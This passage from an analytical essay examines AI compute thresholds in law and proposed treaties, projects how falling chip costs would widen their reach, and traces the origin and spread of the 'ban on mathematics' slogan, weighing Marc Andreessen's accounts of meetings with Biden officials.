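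A cap could also make methods improve faster. One reader of Zvi's essay argued that if the law rationed operations, researchers would work mostly on doing more with fewer, and the count would become a steadily worse measure of the danger. Another doubted that any government would lower a limit it had set, and concluded that a useful limit might have to start low enough to exclude GPT-4. These objections are strong, and together they explain why the strictest proposals cover more than training runs.

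### Limits on research

If the ceiling stays where it is, the other way to limit what AI systems can do is to stop people from finding better methods. PauseAI would consider limiting the publication of training algorithms, and it says governments could ban such papers by the means they use against illegal pornography. Its example of a sudden advance is the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. PauseAI would also consider limiting progress in computer chips. The next version, PauseAI (2025), kept both ideas.

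The Gladstone plan also discusses controls on publishing research into AI capabilities. According to Zvi, who thought the idea went too far, the plan raises the concern that such research often happens outside the big companies, and it mentions DPO and FlashAttention. DPO is a formula for training a model on people's preferences between answers. FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation to get the same result faster, by having the chip spend less time fetching numbers from memory.

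MIRI's agreement goes furthest because it would restrict research into AI algorithms and other work that would undermine the agreement. Member countries would enforce these restrictions by law. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, likewise argue that publishing research on more powerful and efficient AI techniques should be illegal.

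The phrase "ban on mathematics" comes closest to the truth here. A new training method is often a few equations and an argument for why they work, and under these rules a researcher could break the law by publishing them. Unlike the Biden order and SB 1047, MIRI's agreement might outlaw a paper on a faster way to multiply matrices, because the method would make AI training cheaper. The phrase is still too broad, because number theorists and statisticians could continue nearly all their work, but "a ban on some mathematical research" would be fair.

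In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI researcher Scher (2025) argues that researchers need time to work out how to build AI safely, and that a limit on training alone would not give them enough time if methods kept improving. He cites arms control agreements as precedents. A closer precedent is American law, which treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret even when a private citizen works it out, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law may do this.

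One weakness of the precedent is that few people outside government need to know how a hydrogen bomb works, whereas thousands of university researchers and companies use and publish AI algorithms. In the United States, a publication ban would also conflict with the prior-restraint reasoning in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, and a treaty cannot override the First Amendment.

Limits on algorithm research would also be harder to enforce than a ceiling on compute. Inspectors can find a warehouse of chips more easily than a researcher improving an algorithm with a notebook and small experiments. Scher acknowledges that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI work is a problem for verification.

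### Limits on owning chips

MIRI's agreement would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The owners would have to keep the chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. MIRI says it chose its limits to exclude most household and personal use. It estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so 16 of them match about 48 to 160 home machines. The agreement would exempt a person with several gaming computers but cover a university department with three standard servers of eight H100s each.

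The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at 80% of their peak speed would take about nine days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring of training begins, and about two and a half years to reach 10^24, where training is prohibited. Someone could therefore train a small model in secret, but could hardly train a large one without exceeding the limit on chips.

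In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower number, eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and would make it illegal to keep more than that without international monitoring. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, also reverses the burden of proof. A developer that exceeded the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to create superintelligence, so it could not defend itself by showing that its model was harmless.

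The MIRI and PauseAI proposals would affect smaller projects. The startup in the earlier table, which the order and the final version of SB 1047 did not cover, uses 1.4 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open model. MIRI's agreement would forbid the project because it exceeds the post-training limit, which corresponds to about $70,000 of rented compute. The agreement would also require monitoring of training that costs $7,000 or more. PauseAI's international agency would have to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, "e.g. 1 billion parameters". Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations and costs around $4,000.

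### Conditions for lifting a ban

Zvi supports licences for large training runs and accepts that the law should forbid training above some level. He thought the lowest realistic level for such a ban was 10^27 operations and the most likely was 10^28. He expected Gladstone's example thresholds to "gravely harm American competitiveness" and push AI development abroad, mostly to friendly countries such as Britain. He thought the same structure would do little damage with higher thresholds.

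The proposals differ on how a ban should end. Aguirre would let the international agency raise the limit once developers could prove that their systems were safe. PauseAI accepts that this may never happen, in which case training would stay illegal. Commenters on MIRI's launch post, *New report*, often objected that its agreement had no exit plan, and some worried that a 30-year pause might end in a sudden rush. One commenter replied that a world able to agree on a pause could also agree on a slow restart. The July 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

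Some supporters of a treaty want less than a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals since 2023 and recommends a compute threshold above which developers would face strict oversight.

The best-known slowdown plans of 2026 rely on other measures. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Both restraints depend on judging how risky or how strong a model is, so no set number of operations would be needed to trigger them.

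## Whether thresholds moved down to ordinary computing

MIRI's agreement would cover a university department with 24 chips from the day it took effect. Opponents of the Biden order and SB 1047 predicted that an ordinary compute threshold would also come to cover such small users over time. Midha, for example, expected SB 1047's threshold to cover small developers soon.

Thresholds could come to cover ordinary computing if officials lowered them, or if they left them unchanged while computing got cheaper and smaller developers passed them.

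### Who could lower the number

The Biden order required the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly. The department proposed changes once, in September 2024, that would have loosened the rules slightly by exempting clusters with slower links, while keeping the general threshold at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order before the department finalized the changes. In January 2025 the department used 10^26 again in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, to define the "controlled models" that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* mentions. It abandoned the framework that May.

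In California, SB 1047 would have let a state agency raise or lower its compute threshold starting in 2027, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, began with a similar power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the July version, in which the Attorney General could rewrite the definition of a covered developer every year but could not extend it to poorer developers, or to those well behind the most advanced, without a new law. By September, according to the committee, lawmakers had removed this power to meet opponents' objections. California's Department of Technology now only advises the legislature on the definitions, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

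The European Commission still has a stronger power. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires it to amend the thresholds as technology develops, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise them, a difficulty that Heim and Koessler had pointed out.

So far the pressure has been to raise the EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare their own companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to move to 10^26 and review the figure periodically. LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) that an internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities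 for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to any change, and *Beyond Training* (September 2026) still lists the threshold at 10^25.

None of these officials lowered a threshold. The EU came closest, settling on an initial threshold a tenth of the American one about six weeks after Biden signed his order.

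### What cheaper chips do to a fixed number

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter with the price buyers paid. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. If the cost of training falls at the same rate, and 10^26 operations cost about $70 million today, then:

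cost after t years = $70 million ÷ 1.49^t

| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Cost of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $70 million | $7 million |
| 5 | $9.5 million | $950,000 |
| 10 | $1.3 million | $130,000 |
| 15 | $180,000 | $18,000 |
| 20 | $24,000 | $2,400 |

The $50 million training run in the earlier table of four developers falls short of 10^26 today but would pass it within a year. A startup that spent $1 million on training a model from scratch would pass it in nearly 11 years, and a student with $1,000 would pass it in 28. Across Epoch's range of uncertainty, 36% to 66% a year, the student would pass it in 22 to 36 years. The startup would cross the European threshold in about five years.

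These dates are rough because Epoch used purchase prices and peak speeds, while a small developer usually rents, and rents rose in 2026. The improvement was also uneven. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Still, the opponents were right that a threshold set as an operation count ends up covering cheap projects if nobody updates it, though Midha's "soon" looks more like a decade for a threshold of 10^26 operations.

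SB 1047's cost test, $100 million adjusted for inflation, would have kept the law from reaching ordinary computing. In ten years that sum would buy nearly 8 × 10^27 operations, so a developer could use more than 70 times the threshold without being covered. The operation count would remain in the law, but the cost test would decide who was covered.

Better methods have the opposite effect. Suppose developers of language models need 2.5 times fewer operations each year to reach the same ability, the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition. In five years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 10^24 operations, which is below both the American and the European thresholds. With cheaper chips as well, the price would fall from $70 million to about $100,000.

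A fixed threshold therefore becomes stricter for someone who wants to do a lot of computing and looser for someone who wants a model with a given ability. Officials who worry about abilities will always have a reason to lower the threshold. The opponents' fear is therefore reasonable, even though no official has yet lowered it for that reason.

### How many models have crossed

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 operations. The published list ends in mid-2025 with 33 models. Another 22 were too close to the threshold or too poorly documented to place. Most developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch often infers it from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

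That error matters most near the 10^26 threshold. Epoch's best-supported estimate above it is 4.6 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 3. Epoch marks its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative, and it estimates 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. With a twofold error, Opus 4 could be below the threshold and GPT-4.5 above it. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counted two public models over 10^26. Opus 4 can't have been one of them, because it came out in May.

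Whether any model passed 10^26 while the Biden order was in force depends on how one dates a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department put the threshold above "all or virtually all" models in use, which left room for an exception. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the first model to pass it. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, about four weeks after the order was revoked.

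The training came earlier, though. At half their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 108 days to perform 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and would pass the 10^26 threshold after 24. Twice as many chips would take 54 days and pass it after 12. Either way, Grok 3, released in February, probably passed the threshold before 20 January, while the order was still in force, although nobody outside the company could use the model until afterwards.

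Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a cautious estimate of 10 and an aggressive one of 80. For 2030 it projected 235, with a range from 61 to 528. It concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. The number of models grows large sooner at a threshold of 10^25, where *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

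The best evidence for the opponents' prediction is what has already happened at a lower number, 10^23 operations. That was about the scale of the largest language models in 2020, when only 11 models exceeded it, according to Epoch AI. By May 2025, Epoch's projection report put the count at 324 or more. A rule written in 2020 to cover only the largest models would by then have covered hundreds, and 10^23 operations now cost about $70,000.

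The developers who have crossed 10^26, however, did it mainly by spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the compute used to train the most advanced language models growing fivefold a year and the cost of training them growing 3.5-fold. Cheaper chips account for the rest. The largest known data centre, xAI's in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and at half its peak speed it would do 10^26 operations in about 37 hours. Reaching 10^26 is much less remarkable for such a company than it was in 2023, but a company with a data centre that size isn't doing ordinary computing.

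### The rules that followed

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Publish safety information, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
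| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | From January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 operations | Federal testing before release | Not passed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber abilities | Voluntary early access for the government | Signed June 2026 |

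The European law is the most exposed to falling prices because it has the lowest threshold and no cost or revenue test. Its duties also have the most force. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists them as model evaluations, risk reduction, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A startup with $1 million would gain little from the right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, because using that right takes time and lawyers.

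SB 53 became narrower and less strict as lawmakers revised it. The July version had no revenue test. The Assembly committee then added one of $100 million to spare smaller startups, and by September lawmakers had raised it to $500 million. They also dropped the independent audits and cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies above the revenue threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

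A developer that passes 10^26 operations but falls below the revenue threshold still has duties in California. It must publish a short report on each new model, covering items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The report can be part of the "model card" that many developers already publish. The developer must also report serious safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in danger, and protect employees who raise concerns. This lower tier has no revenue or cost threshold, so at Epoch's rate it would cover a $1.3 million project in ten years unless the legislature acts. Opponents' prediction would then have come true in California, though the paperwork would take a few days.

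New York's and Illinois's laws are also aimed at large companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

The federal bill closest to a licence is the one that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not deploy the models unless they did. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would apply regardless of a developer's revenue.

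*Beyond Training* found that none of the compute-threshold rules it reviewed, including the EU's, imposed any duties for inference. People who run models on their own computers, or pay a company to run them, have no duties under these thresholds, however much compute they use.

### A secret benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, more than 16 months after he revoked the Biden order. Instead of counting operations, it uses a test of what a model can do in cyberattacks. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process:

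1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
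4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Developers take part in the scheme voluntarily, and under section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A benchmark fixes several faults that critics found in compute thresholds. It covers a small model that is good at breaking into networks and leaves out a large one that isn't. Nobody has to decide whether to count the compute used for distillation or inference. The benchmark also doesn't go out of date when chips get cheaper. Because the test is secret, developers can't easily train a model to do badly on it. Publishing the pass mark might also tell attackers which models are worth stealing.

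The drawback, which Heim and Koessler saw in any test of abilities, is that a developer has to build at least part of a model before it can learn whether the rule applies. Under the order, it also has to ask the government. Agencies may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but researchers without a security clearance may never learn what the threshold is. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might not qualify.

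If the NSA's director lowers the classified threshold until it covers routine models, the public will have no number to compare with the old one. The EU's threshold is public and still 10^25, and the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*). Opponents of the 10^26 threshold wanted rules based on real dangers. This order comes closer to that than the Biden order did, but it also gives officials discretion that a published compute threshold would have limited.

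Because the scheme is voluntary, it limits the harm that discretion can do, at least on paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the scheme may do too little. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of the models in federal systems would give attackers a target.

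The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The Commerce Department did this with export controls ten days after Trump signed the order, and relented on 1 July. Officials did not count operations to impose the suspension, and no compute threshold had ever stopped a company from offering a particular model in the United States.

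### How far the record goes

Officials were predicted to lower the thresholds, but so far they haven't. Fixed thresholds are covering more and more developers, as predicted, but so far only companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run. The calculation above suggests that $1 million projects will first reach the European threshold in the early 2030s and the American one in the late 2030s. Three years of evidence can't refute that prediction, and a legislature could still prevent this by adding a financial test or raising the threshold.

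The record does not show what officials would have done without opposition. California's lawmakers narrowed SB 53 because industry groups objected, and France and Germany pressed for a higher European threshold. The thresholds might have stayed where they were anyway, or warnings that they would creep down may have helped to prevent it. If so, the critics who gave those warnings deserve some credit, even though their prediction did not come true.

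The evidence is weakest on the proposals that worried opponents most. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. No country has adopted any of them, so nobody has seen how a cap works once an agency is running it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start monitoring training at 10^22 operations, which MIRI considers high enough that "hobbyists would not accidentally break the threshold". At Epoch's rate, the cost of that much training would fall from about $7,000 today to $950 in five years and $130 in ten.

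## How the phrase spread

The joke about regulating matrix multiplication is older than any compute threshold in law. Its earliest traceable use was in a live audio conversation on Twitter in early March 2023, almost eight months before President Biden signed his order. A transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), is dated 3 March. The hosts were part of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible and sees people who worry about AI as the main obstacle.

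One of the movement's founders, who goes by bayeslord, was worried about two ideas being discussed at the time: limits on the sale of AI chips and licences for training models. "Maybe we will get a regulatory body solely for regulating matrix multiplication," bayeslord said, predicting that algorithms would get stuck in billion-dollar phase 3 trials, the last and most expensive stage of testing a medicine.

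Marc Andreessen was also in the conversation, under his handle pmarca, but he didn't take up the joke. He next asked what might turn the dispute violent. Later Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit, complained that the movement had no catchy reply to the claim that AI would kill everyone. Bayeslord agreed, though neither seems to have considered the joke as a possible reply.

Someone may well have made the joke earlier, since engineers had long teased each other that neural networks were only matrix multiplication, and most talk on Twitter left no transcript. The idea it mocked also had some basis in fact. Two weeks before, a forum post called *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window* (2023) had urged governments to stop the development of faster chips that apply one instruction to many numbers at once, which is how computers multiply large matrices quickly.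 The post described these chips as "the enriched uranium of AI".

### From a joke to an argument

Andreessen spent the rest of 2023 popularising the premise. In June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he defined AI as "the application of mathematics and software code" to teaching computers. He was responding to fear of AI, as he was in his remarks to Stratechery that summer, and no American law then had a compute threshold to attack. In October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, it named BasedBeffJezos, another founder of e/acc and a speaker in the March conversation, as a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. The founders recalled drawing between five and 20 people to their early audio chats, at three or four in the morning, and now a billionaire investor was recommending them to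 the public.

Biden signed the order on 30 October. Two days later Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, turned the premise into an argument about rights in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (Togelius, 2023), which doesn't mention the order. He wrote that current AI systems largely rely on large matrix multiplications, which are school or first-year college mathematics and can run on any computer, and that developers can reach the same ability by many methods. He argued that a regulator who wanted to stop advanced AI would therefore have to watch what people compute on their own laptops and phones, under a definition that kept changing. He proposed that lawmakers instead recognise that "freedom of speech includes freedom to compute" and ban attempts to regulate large models.

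His argument has some force against a law meant to block every route to advanced AI, and the strictest proposed caps do extend to research and small clusters. But it has little force against a threshold of 10^26 operations. A laptop performing 10^12 operations a second would need about three million years to reach that threshold. A million such laptops would need about three years, even if they lost no time passing data to one another.

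Other comparisons also circulated that month. Sinofsky compared the order with limits on databases and microprocessors. Willison (2023) quoted François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, as saying that caps on compute were like "size caps on databases or transistor count caps on electronics". These comparisons were arguably better, because a database, like a training run, can be large or small, and a law could exempt the small ones. But listeners need to know what a database is for to understand them, and neither became a slogan.

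### The SB 1047 campaign

Critics of SB 1047 on X (formerly Twitter) in late April 2024 mostly predicted that companies would leave California, open-source developers would suffer, and large firms would capture the regulator. Mathematics was not their main subject. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* joked that people on Twitter had said the bill would ban open-source AI, then all AI, then "all technology more complicated than a toaster". The blogger was sceptical of the bill at first but changed his mind after reading a closer analysis of its text.

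People in the campaign that summer used "mathematics" in at least two senses. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, used it to mean a fact that no legislature can alter. Howard (2024) argued in *Politicians can't change math*, published on 28 June, that nobody can guarantee a released model will never cause harm, because other people can change it. This is sound for open models, although it is a finding from engineering practice, not a theorem. But he misdescribed the bill, writing that it held developers responsible even if others changed up to 25% of the weights. The 25% in the June text was a share of the original training compute. Fine-tuning can alter every weight slightly with a tiny fraction of that compute, so the real rule was stricter for developers than the one he described.

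Ben Horowitz used the word "math" in the sense that caught on when he complained on a podcast that summer about limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". According to ABC News, the rest of his point concerned competition. He said regulators wrongly believed that only a handful of big companies would ever make the most capable models, and that officials could put "flaming hoops" in front of those companies and watch them jump through. He was worried about companies that couldn't meet such requirements.

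a16z used different language in writing. The opening paragraph of its 2 August reply to Scott Wiener's letter of 1 July grants that he meant well, but predicts that the bill will hold back innovation and investment, weaken America's lead and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" (a16z, 2024). A senator's lawyers could have challenged a claim that the bill banned arithmetic, but nobody would do so on a podcast. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, written from the supporters' side, describes the firm's campaign as especially public and confrontational.

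In September the Associated Press brought the phrase to general readers, in the same report that confused a number of operations with a speed. Governor Newsom did not repeat the phrase when he vetoed the bill at the end of that month. He mainly objected that the threshold would miss dangerous small models, which is nearly the opposite complaint. Senator Wiener's office replied that the veto left the companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The slogan may have helped create opposition that Newsom noticed, but his published reasons do not rely on it.

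### What Andreessen said about the May meetings

The most widely quoted version of the charge came from outside the California campaign. In January 2024 Andreessen had called the Biden order "quite benign" in its direct instructions. He also told Conversations with Tyler that its best feature was that it "didn't overtly attempt to kill AI", and that officials had discussed much worse ideas while drafting it.

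In May Andreessen and Horowitz met senior White House staff in Washington. On 16 July, in *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) told their podcast's listeners which candidate they would support. Hetzner's Fortune article *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* reported their warning to the officials that regulating AI as a technology could end in a ban on some kinds of higher mathematics. Andreessen then gave what he called a "verbatim" account of the officials' answer. He told the story again on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly* in December, and to Ross Douthat of the New York Times in January 2025. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* quotes the Douthat interview at length.

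| | July 2024 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the investors had just said | Regulating the technology could mean banning some higher mathematics | The mathematics of AI is already public, so nobody can lock it down | Open-source AI is "just math and code on the internet" |
| What the government did to physics | Made "whole entire areas" state secrets "in the nuclear era", and "that research vanished" | Took entire areas out of the research community in the Cold War, so that branches "went dark" | "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War" |
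| What it could do to mathematics | "We will classify any area of math" that leads in a bad direction, "and it will end" | The same to "the math underneath AI", if officials decide they need to | The same "for math or A.I.", if officials need to |

The core of the story is the same each time. An official mentions nuclear secrecy and says that the government could treat mathematics the same way. This consistency is some reason to believe that a conversation of this kind took place, although repetition by one man does not add a second witness. Horowitz was also there and helped tell the story in July, but he had the same stake in it.

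The three versions differ too much for more than one to be verbatim. In July the officials are certain that the mathematics "will end", but in the later versions they would act only if they had to. The claim that physics research vanished becomes a claim that it went dark, and the January version leaves it out. Small changes like these are normal when somebody retells a conversation for eight months, but they matter here mainly because he vouched for the angriest wording.

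In all three versions, the investors bring up mathematics first. The officials answer the argument that AI is only math, and that nobody can control math, by citing a case in which the government did control a science. As Andreessen tells it, then, the remark sounds more like a retort, or a boast about power, than the announcement of a plan. The famous line about "linear algebra being declared a state secret" was his description of what he feared, and he did not attribute it to any official.

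Andreessen's accounts also differ on how much the meetings influenced his decision to endorse Donald Trump. In July he told listeners that a proposed 25% tax on the unrealised gains of very rich people was "the final straw" and "the thing that tipped me hard". In November he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the meetings were the most alarming he had ever been in. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, and Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" The Examiner's account of the interview describes a plan to allow two or three companies under complete government control and to keep startups out, but it does not include the remark about mathematics.

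That plan is hard to reconcile with what Andreessen said on the July podcast. He said the Biden order would set up "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries, and asked whether officials did not understand what they were doing or were doing it deliberately. If officials had told him in May that they meant to have only two or three companies, he already knew the answer. He may have asked for effect, since the broadcast was long and partisan. Still, his most detailed claims of an explicit plan came after the election.

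### Weighing the account

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared on *Honestly* soon after Andreessen did, and Weiss asked him about the claim that the administration wanted a few protected companies. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he replied, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he and other companies had been in a room with the administration, but nobody had ever proposed such an arrangement. He doubted that the administration was competent enough to run a conspiracy.

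Altman's denial is limited evidence. He was not at Andreessen's meetings, and he had a reason to deny the plan because his company would have been among the winners. The exchange that Fox Business reports is only about the number of companies. Weiss did not ask about the remark on mathematics, so Altman neither confirmed nor denied it.

Andreessen named no officials in any of these versions. He told Douthat only that they were "very senior people" in the president's "inner core". Nobody has produced notes or a recording, and the articles in Fortune, the Washington Examiner and Fox Business include no reply from the people he met. Even a sympathetic conservative blogger who watched the whole Rogan interview complained, in Power Line's *Is it still a conspiracy theory if its true* (2024), that it was "not at all clear" whether Andreessen had been in the room or who had laid out the plan.

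The administration's public acts are strong evidence against the idea that classifying mathematics was on its agenda. On 30 July 2024, two weeks after the podcast, a Commerce Department agency published a report on open models that the Biden order had commissioned. The agency advised the government to monitor the risks of these models but not to restrict them on the available evidence. In September the same department proposed its reporting rule, which would have kept only companies' own business information secret. None of this disproves the remark, since an official can say something in a meeting that never becomes policy.

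### Physics and cryptography

The historical claim in the remark is partly right. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of "restricted data" covering information about making nuclear weapons and producing the material for them. Under the act, officials kept weapon design and uranium enrichment secret, and they did the same with much of reactor engineering until the mid-1950s. They also kept research on fusion power secret until the United States and Britain declassified their work in 1958. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

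But the research continued at Los Alamos and other laboratories, where the government hired thousands of scientists, and the classified fields grew. Most nuclear physics stayed in the open journals throughout. Secrecy was also easier to keep because few people had the uranium and the very large factory needed to use the information. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case when others published similar material.

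The government's one serious attempt to control mathematics done outside government is a better test of the threat. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to a professional society of engineers, warning that its members might break arms export laws by presenting papers on cryptography. At a conference that autumn, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' results himself because the university's lawyer thought a professor would be safer in court than a student. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one from a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew both after public protest. In 1980 the NSA tried to take over funding for part of the computer scientist Leonard Adleman's research, which alarmed him and his colleagues because the agency could classify work it funded.

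The NSA's director then negotiated a voluntary review system. From 1981, authors could send their papers to the agency before publication, and it could ask them to leave something out. Researchers went on publishing, and cryptography became a large public field.

Governments have kept some mathematics secret, but only what their own employees discovered. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. American academics found it independently within a few years, but GCHQ kept its own discovery secret until 1997, by which time the method was protecting credit card payments on the internet.

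American officials would have even less legal authority to keep AI research secret, because no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act covers algorithms. The executive order on ordinary government secrets lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They could not classify a startup's training method unless Congress passed a new law, and the courts would have to reconcile that law with the First Amendment. Linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that deals with matrices, has been in student textbooks for more than a century. A secrecy law could at most cover new training methods, and the largest AI companies already keep many of those secret.

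### Why this version caught on

The phrase is short and its premise is true, which makes it hard to answer briefly. Horowitz made the charge in seven words, but Wiener needed a letter to explain what the threshold was for. That helps explain why the phrase spread further than the database comparison. It doesn't explain the timing, because training was just as much matrix multiplication in March 2023, when the joke didn't catch on.

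The encryption fight had made the charge plausible to engineers. Programmers over 40 remembered that the government had treated code as a munition and lost. Andreessen remembered this better than most because his company, Netscape, had to ship a weakened version of its browser to foreign customers. But the story that spread the phrase furthest drew on nuclear secrecy, where the government had largely succeeded, and it made the charge frightening to people who had never heard of the encryption fight.

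The investors also had money at stake, because their firm had backed xAI, Mistral and Character.AI, and rules on powerful or open models could reduce what such companies were worth. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* notes in its introduction to the December interview that Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, and that he and his wife were small early investors in the outlet, which was broadcasting his account. The investors therefore had both a motive to repeat the phrase and the means to do so, though this does not make the account false.

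Judging by the dates, the presidential endorsement was probably the largest single cause of the phrase's spread. By July 2024 the premise was old, the encryption cases were older, and the firm had held AI investments for some time. But two famous investors were now explaining on air why they were changing parties, and this drew reporters who would never have covered a complaint about matrix multiplication. The SB 1047 campaign peaked in the same weeks, so nobody can separate the two effects cleanly.

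### The clip returns

The December 2024 clip circulated again in 2026. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the technology of Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models outside its terms of service. Two days later David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, reposted the video of Andreessen describing the Biden officials' plans. "True," he wrote, and asked readers to guess where those Biden staff members had gone to work, the answer being Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative media watchdog, reported nearly 60 million views, a count of appearances on a screen, not of people who listened.

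The passages that MRC quotes no longer mention mathematics. They are about two or three companies in a "government cocoon" and startups that would not be "allowed to exist". The story began as a defence of startups against regulators, but Sacks was a government official when he used it in the government's quarrel with one company. Some Biden officials later joined Anthropic, but that is weak evidence about what others said in a meeting two years earlier.

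### Right-to-compute laws

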